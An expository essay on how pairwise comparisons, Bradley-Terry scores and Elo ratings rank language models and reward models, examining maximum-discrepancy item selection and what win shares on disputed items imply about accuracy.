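# The validity of AI rankings built from adversarially chosen comparisons

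## Scores from pairwise comparisons and what can be selected

Pairwise ranking orders systems by comparing them two at a time. An evaluator gives two systems the same item (a test case, such as a prompt or a question), a judge decides which did better, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into one score per system. Researchers use this method to rank language models and reward models, which score a language model's responses to provide its training signal. Items are cheap to collect, but verdicts are expensive, especially when the judge is a person. Some evaluators therefore search a large pool for the items on which two systems disagree most and get verdicts only on those.

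Suppose two reward models compare 10,000 items, each a prompt with two candidate responses. The models prefer the same response on 9,800 items and opposite responses on the other 200. An evaluator picks the ten sharpest disagreements, a judge names the better response in each, and the first model is right on seven. The standard calculation gives the first model a lead of 0.85. That number alone is not enough to determine whether the lead describes the two models on the ten items, the 200 or all 10,000.

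Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a procedure of this form, a maximum discrepancy competition, to rank ten real reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they took the ten items with the largest disagreement, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 450. Judging every pair of responses in their pool would have taken 10,000 verdicts. The resulting order differs substantially from the order on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark for reward models.

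### The Bradley-Terry model

The scores in such rankings usually come from the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Zermelo first set it out in the 1920s, in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each system $i$ has a single score $s_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

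The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are then $e^{s_i-s_j}$, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Seven wins and three losses give odds of 7/3, and $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, the figure in the opening case.

With more than two systems the scores have to fit many results at once. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and let $m_{ij}=c_{ij}+c_{ji}$ be the number of times the two met. If the outcomes are independent, the log-likelihood of the results, up to a constant, is

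$$\ell(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left[c_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+c_{ji}\ln p_{ji}\right],$$

and the fitted scores are the ones that make this sum as large as possible. Its slope shows what the fit does. A small rise in $s_k$ changes $\ln p_{kj}$ at the rate $1-p_{kj}$ and changes $\ln p_{jk}$ at the rate $-p_{kj}$. Adding up over all opponents gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k}=\sum_j\left(c_{kj}-m_{kj}\,p_{kj}\right).$$

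At the maximum, this slope is zero for every system, so the number of wins $k$ had, $\sum_j c_{kj}$, equals the number the fitted scores predict, $\sum_j m_{kj}p_{kj}$. Hamilton and colleagues call this condition the retrodictive criterion.

The condition constrains each system's total wins, but not its wins in each pairing. Suppose A, B and C meet ten times per pair, and A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times and A beats C seven times. The win totals are 14, 10 and 6. The fitted scores are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58, which give predicted wins of 6.4 for A against B, 6.4 for B against C and 7.6 for A against C. These predictions match each system's win total exactly, but all three differ from the seven wins observed in each pairing.

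For a given number of meetings per pair, only the win totals affect the scores. If each pair of three systems meets once, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every system has one win and all three scores are equal. Reversing all three results would not change the scores.

A single score per system is thus a strong simplification. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, $n$ systems have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win probabilities, which the model describes with $n-1$ free numbers. For ten reward models, nine numbers describe 45 probabilities. The model is misspecified when no set of scores reproduces the true win probabilities. A system that wins every comparison also has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Luo and colleagues add a very small penalty on large scores, which, among other things, keeps them finite.

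Because the formula contains only $s_i-s_j$, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. An evaluator therefore has to fix the zero by convention, such as by making the scores sum to zero or setting one system's score to zero. In the ranking of ten reward models, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 has a score of 0.000 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a score of −1.059. The negative score means only that the second model ranks below the first, not that it is bad or worse than guessing.

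Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a judge who likes all the objects from one who dislikes them all, because both can give identical verdicts on every pair. Two separate studies can be merged onto one scale only if at least one object appears in both.

### Elo ratings

Many leaderboards print their scores as Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, who designed the system for chess. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the expected result for A is

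$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

and after a match with result $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) the new rating is $R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$. B loses whatever A gains. The constant $K$ sets the size of the step; chess federations have commonly used 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, note.

Elo fits the Bradley-Terry model one match at a time. For a single match, the slope derived above reduces to $S_A-p_{AB}$, the bracketed term in the Elo update. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) therefore describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. After each match, the ratings move a short way in the direction that makes the result more probable. The original version of Elo used the normal curve, while today's uses the logistic curve, as *Simplified Kalman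 filter for online rating* (2021) explains.

Updating ratings after each match makes them depend on the order of the matches. Suppose two models start at 1500 with $K=32$, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1516, then loses about 17.5 points as a slight favourite, and ends at 1498.5 against B's 1501.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped, so whoever wins last finishes about three points ahead. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled them. When the models were nearly equal, the ratings from a single ordering were unstable, but averaging over at least 100 orderings stabilised them. Favouring recent results makes sense for a chess player who improves, but much less for a language model whose weights do not change. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the results together does not depend on their order. Arena, a public website where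 users vote between the answers of two models, names Bradley-Terry in its *FAQ* as the method behind its rankings.

A Bradley-Terry gap of 1 means odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.718 to 1, which is a win probability of $2.718/3.718$, or about 73%. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Since $\ln 10$ is about 2.303, 400 Elo points equal 2.303 Bradley-Terry units, and one unit equals $400/2.303$, or about 174 Elo points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses this conversion and adds 1500 to every rating, which again has no effect on any comparison.

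At the top of the reward-model ranking, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 2.488 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 1.271. By the same arithmetic, the gap of 1.217 corresponds to about 211 Elo points and a 77% chance that the Skywork model wins. But a win here means that the judge sided with one model against the other on an item found by searching for disagreement, so the 77% can't be assumed to hold for ordinary items.

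### The target quantity

The evaluator decides what quantity the 77% should estimate. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on this choice even when nobody has searched for difficult items. Two leading entries on SWE-bench, a test of programming agents on 500 tasks from several code repositories, solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the tasks. If every task counts equally, the first entry leads by two tasks. If every repository counts equally instead, the same runs give different averages, which may put the two entries in a different order.

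The choice of judge is also part of the target. On AgentRewardBench, another test of agents in Huang's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by expert labels, while GPT-4o ranks first by labels from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each order can be correct for its own quantity, so calling either one "the valid ranking" requires first specifying the quantity of interest.

Psychologists took this position on their own tests long ago. Kim and Baghestani (2025) recall in *How Many Language Testing Publications Use the Unqualified Phrase* that the field's professional standards reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test", because validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores. The same test can support one use but not another.

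For rankings of language models and reward models, three targets cover most of what readers have in mind.

Average accuracy is the share of items in a stated population that a system gets right. A reward model gets an item right when it prefers the response that the judge prefers. The population might be the pool of 10,000 items in the opening case, or the requests that a particular product receives in a month. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, an accuracy figure is meaningful for one system alone.

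Preference on typical use concerns which system people would rather have on the prompts they actually send, and it needs no notion of a correct answer. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, give it an exact form. Let $q_{kj}$ be the true rate at which people prefer system $k$ to system $j$ over a fixed population of prompts. Their target scores are the ones for which

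$$\sum_{j\neq k}\left(q_{kj}-p_{kj}\right)=0 \quad\text{for every system } k.$$

This is the earlier condition on win totals, but with true rates instead of observed counts and with every pair of systems weighted equally. The definition still applies when the model is misspecified, in which case it gives the best-fitting scores. It also doesn't depend on how the data are collected, so an evaluator can check whether a given way of collecting comparisons recovers those scores.

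Resistance to failure is a measure of a system's worst behaviour rather than its average. One reward model might be right on 95% of ordinary items yet prefer the shorter answer nearly every time a question needs a long one. A second might be right on 93% and have no such weakness. The first has the higher average accuracy, but a developer who will train a language model against the reward model for weeks, and expects the training to find any weakness, may well want the second. To define this target exactly, an evaluator must specify what counts as a failure and how hard someone has searched for one, because a longer search finds more.

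Luo and colleagues say they aim to measure generalization to unseen prompts and shifting distributions, and to expose systematic failures. "Generalization" could mean average accuracy on new prompts or accuracy on the contentious ones, and a method might measure one well and the other badly.

### What can be selected

Between the target and the published score lie several choices about which evidence to use.

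Item selection is the rule for choosing the items on which two systems are compared. For example, the rule might be to draw items at random from the pool or to take those on which the systems disagree most. On Arena, the items are whatever prompts users type.

The schedule is how often each pair of systems meets. Luo and colleagues gave every pair ten items, but Arena's schedule is less even. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have equal chances of appearing, though new or leading ones appear more often, and at least 20% of votes compare two public models. Arena says its regression reweights the votes so that these frequencies do not bias the scores. Sargent and colleagues point out that without such an adjustment, a misspecified statistical model gives frequently sampled pairs more influence, so two schedules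 can produce different rankings even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

Published results are selected after the judging. Arena lets a company test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and sends it the results privately, so the company can see the scores before deciding which variant to release. If a model is already public, Arena does not stop a test once it has begun, and publishes the score. If a privately tested variant is later released, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived.

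These choices are independent of one another. The reward-model competition selects items very strongly, keeps its schedule even and reports all ten models. Arena leaves the items to its users, varies the schedule and permits private testing. Evidence that a ranking is free of one distortion does not show that it is free of the others, and correcting for an uneven schedule does not correct for unusual items.

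Items can be selected in two ways, with very different effects. Symmetric selection treats the two systems alike, so swapping their names would not change which items are chosen, and either system may be the one that is wrong. One-sided selection picks items that one named system fails.

Suppose system A is right on 900 of 1,000 items and system B on 800. Both are right on 740, only A on 160, only B on 60, and neither on 40. A symmetric rule keeps the 220 items on which exactly one system is right, and A wins 160 of those, or 73%. A one-sided rule keeps only the 100 items that A gets wrong. B is right on 60 of them, while A, the better system on the full set, scores zero by construction.

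A symmetric selection rule can still yield items that all count against one model. A search for the ten sharpest disagreements could return ten items on which A is wrong, but only a rule that selects A's failures guarantees that result. An evaluator can find disagreements between two reward models from their outputs alone, but to collect the items that A fails, the evaluator must already have a verdict or an answer key for each.

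## How items are chosen to maximise disagreement

The practice of comparing models where they disagree most began in research on human vision. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, studied computer models that predict what people perceive, such as the contrast of a pattern or the quality of a photograph. Researchers usually test such models by collecting human judgements on a fixed set of images and counting how many each model predicts correctly. Wang and Simoncelli objected that people cannot judge enough images to cover the space of possible ones. An image with $N$ pixels is a point in $N$ dimensions, and even one sample from each orthant (the counterpart of a quadrant in higher dimensions) would take $2^N$ images. They proposed that a computer instead construct the few images most likely to prove one of two models wrong.

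### Comparing models by refuting them

Their simplest example is a light square on a darker background. One model defines perceived contrast as the luminance of the square minus that of the background, $L_2-L_1$. The other divides this difference by the luminance of the background, $(L_2-L_1)/L_1$. A square of luminance 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 60 on a background of 50 both have a difference of 10, so the difference model predicts equal contrast, but their ratios are 1 and 0.2. If people easily see which square stands out more, the difference model is wrong. The ratio model can be tested the same way with a square of 20 on 10 and a square of 100 on 50, which both have a ratio of 1 but have differences of 10 and 50.

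The general procedure holds one model's prediction fixed and finds the two stimuli for which the other model's prediction is highest and lowest. People then try to tell the two stimuli apart. Afterwards the models swap roles. The better model is the one for which people more easily distinguish the stimuli with its highest and lowest predictions.

Wang and Simoncelli applied this method to two measures of how badly an image has deteriorated. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of the damaged image and the original. The structural similarity index compares small patches of the two images by their brightness, variation and correlation. From ten photographs at ten levels of added noise, Wang and Simoncelli generated 200 pairs of images that one measure scored as equal and the other as far apart. Five people saw each pair twice. At medium and high noise levels,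 they found it much easier to distinguish images with equal mean squared error than images with equal structural similarity. Mean squared error was the weaker measure in this test because it scored visibly different images as equal.

Wang and Simoncelli wrote that the method can't prove a model correct, and that it complements the usual test on a broad set of images but doesn't replace it. Sometimes each model can be used to refute the other, and then there may be no way to say which is better.

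*Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) argues more boldly for refutation, saying that verifying a quality model across all images looks hopeless but that in theory a single counterexample is enough to fail it. A single counterexample does refute the claim that a model is never wrong. But every model in practical use is wrong somewhere, so a long enough search will find a counterexample to each of them. Ranking them requires comparing how many failures each has or how serious they are, and one counterexample doesn't show how often a model fails.

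Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a similar search for a purpose that suits it better, testing neural networks as rival hypotheses about how people recognise images. They synthesised images of digits and small objects that the networks classified differently, asked people what the images showed, and measured how well each network predicted the answers. Networks that model the distribution of images did better than networks that only map images to labels, but none explained the human answers fully. These findings concern mechanisms, and a hypothesis about human vision should hold for strange images as well as ordinary ones. Images on which all the hypotheses agree can't distinguish between them. Someone choosing a system to use also needs to know how often the cases where systems disagree come up.

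### From two models to a group

Wang and Simoncelli's method of constructing images requires the gradients of both models and compares only two models at a time. In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2020) instead searched a pool of 99,624 images, which they made by compressing, blurring and adding noise to 4,744 photographs. They compared 16 image-quality models. Each model in turn was the "defender", and its predictions sorted the pool into six levels of quality. Within each level, every other model in turn was the "attacker", and the two images with the largest difference in its predicted quality formed a pair. This gave $16\times15\times6=1{,}440$ pairs, which 31 people rated. An attack succeeded if people saw a large difference between two images that the defender scored as similar.

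Each model received two scores, one for aggressiveness (how well it exposes other models' failures) and one for resistance (how well it holds up against them). Ma and colleagues point out that a model that is very accurate on most images but poor on a few corner cases would score high on aggressiveness and low on resistance. A large gap between the two scores would therefore reveal a generally good model with a specific defect. The later competitions between language models and between reward models produce only one score per model, so they can't reveal this.

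Ma and colleagues checked their method against ordinary testing on a smaller collection of 866 distorted images that all had human ratings. Ranking the 16 models by their average error on the whole collection gave nearly the same order as the competition, with rank correlations of 0.953 for aggressiveness and 0.941 for resistance, where 1 means identical orders. This is good evidence that selected items can recover an overall ranking. But the competition's results on the small collection matched its results on the large pool less closely, with correlations of only 0.618 for aggressiveness and 0.726 for resistance, so the choice of pool affected the order far more than the choice between average error and extreme pairs. Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker models in their experiment tended to do badly at every level of quality, which would help explain why a few extreme pairs represented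 the rest so well.

In 2020 *I Am Going MAD* extended the idea to image classifiers, which output labels instead of quality scores, and again treated the classifier that is harder to refute as the better one. Researchers still use the group competition on image-quality models, often as a diagnostic. *HIFC-IQA* (2026) shows a few of the selected image pairs to illustrate where a rival model fails. *SHAMISA* (2026) collects no human ratings and instead compares the largest gaps in an attacker's scores between two images that the defender scores alike. A small gap means that the two models agree, but they could both be wrong.

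### The version for language models

An evaluator can measure how much two image-quality models disagree by subtracting their scores, but language models output text, so comparing them requires another measure. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity in meaning between two models' answers and looked for the instructions on which it was lowest.

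Feng and colleagues compared eight models in four scenarios: scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding. For each scenario, they took 3,000 instructions from existing datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro write 30,000 variations on them. All eight models then answered every variation. To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each scenario required 840,000 automated comparisons.

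The next item for models $i$ and $j$ was the instruction $x$ with the lowest value of

$$M\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big)+\lambda\,M(x,\mathcal{I}),$$

where $f_i(x)$ and $f_j(x)$ are the two answers, $M$ is the similarity, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of instructions already chosen for this pair. The second term penalises an instruction that resembles earlier choices, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, four of the top ten writing instructions were about poetry. With it, nearly every instruction posed a different kind of task.

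Feng and colleagues took ten items per pair of models, or 280 comparisons per scenario. Thirteen graduate students judged the comparisons, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Elo updates turned the results into ratings, which were averaged over 1,000 random resamples to reduce the effect of comparison order.

Two answers can have low similarity without one being better. Two good stories about the same subject, for example, may have little in common. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an item does little to show which model should rank higher if both answers are good, or if both fail in different ways. The rule also affects what kind of item is selected. Most of the selected writing instructions were open-ended requests, and on these the judges tended to prefer longer and more detailed answers. GPT-4-Turbo, which came first in writing, averaged 455 words per answer, and ChatGLM3-6B,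 which came last, averaged 221. Length might have mattered less in a pool with more requests for short, factual writing.

The overall order was close to that of Chatbot Arena (now Arena) on 7 February 2024, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The first five places were identical. The only difference was that Vicuna-13B came last in the competition and sixth on Arena, which moved two other models by one place each. This is impressive for so few human verdicts. However, the eight models varied widely in strength, and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, gave an order that correlates with the competition's at 0.90.

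A sharper test compared the judges' ranking with a ranking by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The two rankings should measure much the same thing, because the reasoning instructions were variations on GSM8K problems and the judges were told to put correctness first. Feng and colleagues ran the test on seven models and repeated it with randomly chosen items.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Elo, least similar answers | Elo, random items |
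|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.7 | 1157 | 1028 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 77.3 | 1132 | 1000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74.9 | 1079 | 1025 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 72.3 | 1018 | 1007 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 60.1 | 953 | 1007 |
| WizardLM-13B | 13.5 | 802 | 987 |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.3 | 858 | 947 |

The selected items ranked the models in the same order as accuracy did, except for the bottom two, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The ranking from random items put OpenChat-3.5 fifth instead of second and had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy. Feng and colleagues state in the version published in 2025 that their method reliably reaches the ranking by accuracy, which they call "golden", with a minimum of instructions.

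The competition ranked the models in almost the same order as accuracy did, but the gaps in Elo did not match the gaps in accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo leads OpenChat-3.5 by 15.4 percentage points in accuracy but only 25 Elo points, while OpenChat-3.5 leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by 2.4 percentage points and 53 Elo points.

The ratings are also much more spread out with selected items, where the top and bottom models are 355 points apart, than with random items, where they are 81 apart. One likely reason is that random maths problems often produce ties. OpenChat-3.5 and GPT-3.5-Turbo solve 77.3% and 74.9% of GSM8K, so they must both be right on at least 52.2% of it, and a judge has little reason to prefer one correct answer over another. Selecting for different answers removes many of these items, which makes the results more decisive and pushes the ratings apart.

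But the size of an Elo spread after a few games also depends on the step size, the constant $K$ in the update formula. Suppose two models start level and one wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap of 191 points. If every match moves the ratings by the average amount, the gap after ten matches is about 19 points with a step of 4 and about 108 points with a step of 32. Feng and colleagues give their step as 4. Each of the seven models had 60 items, and at that step even 60 straight wins would raise a rating by only about 100 points from its starting value of 1000, because each win adds less as the winner's lead grows. A rating of 1157 therefore implies that several people judged each item or that the step was larger. The comparison between 355 and 81 still shows that selected items gave clearer results, as long as the step and the number of verdicts were the same for both, but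 neither figure alone measures how far apart the models are.

A further experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They repeated the writing scenario with three different measures of similarity, and the order of the eight models hardly changed. The gap between the first and last models was 301 points with the original embeddings, 182 when GPT-4 judged similarity, and 115 with BERTScore, an older measure of textual similarity.

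### The version for reward models

Reward models output numbers, so Luo and colleagues could again measure disagreement by subtraction. They collected prompts from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, maths, coding, truthfulness and everyday reasoning, and rewrote them to reduce the chance that they had appeared in any reward model's training data. For each of 1,000 prompts, five language models from a group of 20 each wrote a response. The five responses form ten pairs per prompt, which gives a pool of 10,000 items.

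Different reward models score on different scales. One may give scores between −5 and 5 and another between 0 and 100. Luo and colleagues therefore rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1:

$$s'=\frac{s-\min}{\max-\min},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores that the model gave to any response in the dataset. The discrepancy between models $A$ and $B$ on a prompt with responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ is then

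$$D=\Big|\big[s'_A(a_1)-s'_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s'_B(a_1)-s'_B(a_2)\big]\Big|.$$

Each bracket measures how strongly one model prefers $a_1$ over $a_2$, so $D$ is large when the two models' preferences are far apart. *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild* (2021) used the same difference of differences to search for pairs of images. Luo and colleagues took the ten items with the largest $D$ for each pair of reward models.

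One selected item is a question about the wavelengths of light that metals emit at different temperatures. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 gave the two responses rescaled scores of 0.021 and 0.694, a strong preference for the second. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B gave them 0.389 and 0.292, a mild preference for the first. The discrepancy is $|-0.673-0.097|=0.770$. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the second response, so ArmoRM won. Most of the discrepancy came from ArmoRM's strong preference, but the Skywork model's loss counted the same as if its own preference had been strong.

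Luo and colleagues counted a win only when exactly one of the two models agreed with the judge. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these wins. They also reported each model's agreement rate, the share of its selected items on which it preferred the same response as the judge.

| Reward model | Bradley-Terry score | Agreement with judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6 |
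| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.753 | 65.3 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.000 | 48.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.507 | 36.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9 |

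The three models of the newer Skywork V2 series are all in the bottom four. The last of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, does markedly worse here than on RewardBench 2, and Luo and colleagues single it out as a striking example of the reshuffle. They conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust such a model is, and that the divergence supports their method. But the two rankings would also diverge if they simply measured different things, or if the competition were wrong. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, count agreement with established rankings in their method's favour. Both positions can be reasonable, because Feng and colleagues want to reach a known ranking efficiently, while Luo and colleagues want to find what the known ranking misses. But Luo and colleagues' aim requires outside evidence of which ranking is right, such as how well each reward model works in training,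 and the reshuffle doesn't provide it.

Luo and colleagues tested whether their ranking was repeatable. Taking only five items per pair gave almost the same order as taking 100. In five runs with new samples of prompts and language models, most reward models kept their rank or moved by one place. On 200 items, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The order is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one sample, though a stable order can still be wrong for a given target.

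Drawing ten random items for each pair of models instead made the ranking vary much more between runs. But this comparison understates how well random sampling can do. All ten reward models had already scored every response, so an evaluator with 450 verdicts on random items could check each verdict against all ten models. Every model would then have 450 results, rather than the 90 it gets from ten items per pair.

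### Why the agreement rates average 50%

An agreement rate of 24.9% looks terrible, since a coin would agree with the judge half the time. But the rates in the table are not accuracies. Each selected item belongs to two models, and if they prefer opposite responses, the judge must agree with exactly one of them. The 450 items then produce 450 agreements among 900 chances to agree, or 50%. If the two models are both right on $R$ items and both wrong on $W$, the average rate is

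$$\frac{450+R-W}{900}.$$

The ten reported rates average 49.9%, so $R$ and $W$ were either both very small or nearly equal. Ten excellent reward models would produce the same average as ten poor ones. The rates show only how the models performed against one another on selected items, and converting them into accuracy requires more information about the pool.

The agreement rates can't serve as a separate check on the Bradley-Terry scores. Luo and colleagues take the strong correlation between the two as confirmation that their framework is robust, but both are based on total wins. Every pair of models had the same number of items, so the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins. When nearly every item has one winner and one loser, a model's agreement rate is its total wins divided by its number of items. Under the fitted scores, the top model, at 2.488, has an average probability of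 91.6% of beating each of the other nine, which is the same as its reported agreement rate.

### How one extreme score changes the selection

Rescaling by the minimum and maximum preserves which response a model prefers but changes how strong the preference looks, and so which items get selected. Because the highest and lowest scores alone set the scale, a single response with an unusually high or low score can greatly affect the selection.

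Suppose the raw scores of models A and B both run from 0 to 10, and the pool contains the three items below. A positive number means the model scores the first response higher, and a negative number means it scores the second higher. If one garbled response to an unrelated prompt is added to the pool and A scores it −40, A's range grows from 10 to 50, and all its rescaled preferences shrink to a fifth of their previous size.

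| Item | A's raw preference | B's raw preference | Discrepancy before | Discrepancy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +6 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Q | +1 | −5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| R | +4 | +8 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

An evaluator who can collect only one verdict would have chosen P before the garbled response and would choose R after it, although neither model's preference has changed on any of the three. Both models prefer the first response on R, so the verdict can't produce a winner. The formula selects items on which the models' preferences differ in strength, even if both models prefer the same response.

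Because A's preferences are so compressed, the selection depends almost entirely on B's. The competition then tests B on its strongest preferences and A on whatever it prefers on the same items. B gains if its strongest preferences are usually correct and loses if they tend to be its worst mistakes. In either case, the result depends partly on a response that neither model will be judged on.

Ma and colleagues dealt with differing scales in another way, using a fitted S-shaped curve to map each image-quality model's output onto a common scale from 0 to 100. The curve flattens at both ends, so an extreme output can't stretch the scale. Percentile ranks could do much the same for reward models, because one garbled response among 5,000 would shift any other response by at most one place. Luo and colleagues varied the number of items, the judge and the sample, but they report no test with a different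 scaling. The five repeated runs offer some reassurance, since each drew new responses and probably new extremes. But if a reward model regularly gives a few responses extreme scores, its preferences would be compressed in every run, so repetition would not reveal the problem.

### The case for selecting by disagreement

Verdicts are expensive to collect, so these methods use nearly all of them on items where the models disagree. When two reward models prefer the same response, the verdict counts for both or against both and can't change which is ahead. If two good models disagree on 2% of items, a random sample of 450 will contain about nine that can separate them, and the worse model could easily be right on most of those nine by chance.

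Model outputs, on the other hand, are easy to generate. With $N$ models and $k$ items per pair, the judge gives $kN(N-1)/2$ verdicts however large the pool is. Luo and colleagues needed 95.5% less judging than the whole pool would have required. An evaluator can therefore keep adding new subjects and prompts. A fixed benchmark stays small because every item needs a label in advance, and once it is public, developers can tune their models to it. Feng and colleagues point out that adding a model requires only $k$ comparisons with each existing one, and that all the earlier verdicts remain usable.

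The selection is symmetric, so an evaluator can't use it to favour one model deliberately. It also finds failures that a random sample would rarely contain. Among their selected items, Luo and colleagues found reward models that preferred short answers when the question called for a full explanation, and models that applied the same standard to poetry as to technical questions. *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020) had already proposed training image-quality models on the items that expose their failures. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 selected items, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599. The model improved in maths but got slightly worse on safety. They compared it only with the same model before fine-tuning, so the gain may come more from the extra data than from how they chose it.

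The strongest part of this case is that two models that prefer the same response are right or wrong together, so leaving out all such items can't change which model is more accurate. That justifies using only the disputed items. Using only the ten with the largest discrepancy requires a further assumption, that whichever model is right in the sharpest disagreements is also right in most of the milder ones.

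## What a score means when only disputed items count

If the judge is always right and rules on every item that two systems dispute, not just the sharpest disagreements, the win share shows which system is more accurate. It doesn't show how much more accurate, and in a ranking of three or more systems even the order can be wrong.

### The disagreement identity

Give systems A and B the same $N$ items. Both are right on $r$ of them, only A on $b$ and only B on $c$. Their accuracies are $(r+b)/N$ and $(r+c)/N$, so the items that both get right cancel in the difference:

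$$\text{acc}_A-\text{acc}_B=\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

The disagreement rate is $d=(b+c)/N$, and A's win share is $w=b/(b+c)$. B's win share is $1-w$, so A's surplus of wins is $b-c=(b+c)\big(w-(1-w)\big)=(b+c)(2w-1)$. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{acc}_A-\text{acc}_B=d\,(2w-1).$$

The factor $2w-1$ is positive when A wins more than half of the disputed items and negative when it wins fewer, so the win share alone determines which system is more accurate overall. The size of the accuracy gap also depends on the disagreement rate $d$, and can't exceed it because $2w-1$ is always between -1 and 1. If two systems disagree on 2% of items, their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, even if one of them wins every dispute.

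In the opening case, two reward models disagreed on 200 of 10,000 items, and the first was right on seven of the ten that the judge saw. If it were right on 70% of all 200, it would win 140 and lose 60. Its lead would then be 80 items in 10,000, or 0.8 percentage points.

An evaluator can count the disputed items between two reward models from their outputs alone. Systems that write their own answers, however, can disagree and both be wrong. Such an item adds nothing to either side of the identity, so the evaluator must exclude it from $d$ and needs an answer key to identify it.

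### How the sizes mislead

For two systems, the difference in Bradley-Terry scores is $\ln\big(w/(1-w)\big)$, where $w$ is the better system's share of wins on disputed items, so it does not depend on the disagreement rate. If two systems dispute 2% of items and the better one wins 90% of those, the accuracy gap is $0.02\times0.8$, or 1.6 points, and the Elo gap is $400\log_{10}9$, or about 382. If a second pair dispute 30% of items and the better one wins 60% of those, the accuracy gap is $0.3\times0.2$, or 6 points, but the Elo gap is only about 70. The second pair are almost four times as far apart in accuracy but less than a fifth as far apart in Elo.

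Real systems show the same pattern. *Decision Models* (2026) reports how many of 1,000 cases both, only one, or neither model configuration got right for each of 55 pairs. The Elo gaps below follow from the counts for three of these pairs.

| Pair | Only first right | Only second right | Disagreement rate (%) | Win share (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-A and SL-N | 21 | 6 | 2.7 | 78 | 1.5 | 218 |
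| SL-I and Clef | 69 | 24 | 9.3 | 74 | 4.5 | 183 |
| SL-I and Q35-F | 175 | 18 | 19.3 | 91 | 15.7 | 395 |

SL-A's lead over SL-N is larger in Elo than SL-I's lead over Clef, but only a third as large in accuracy. The Elo gap in the last row is close to the first invented pair's gap of 382, but the accuracy gap in that row is nearly ten times the invented pair's.

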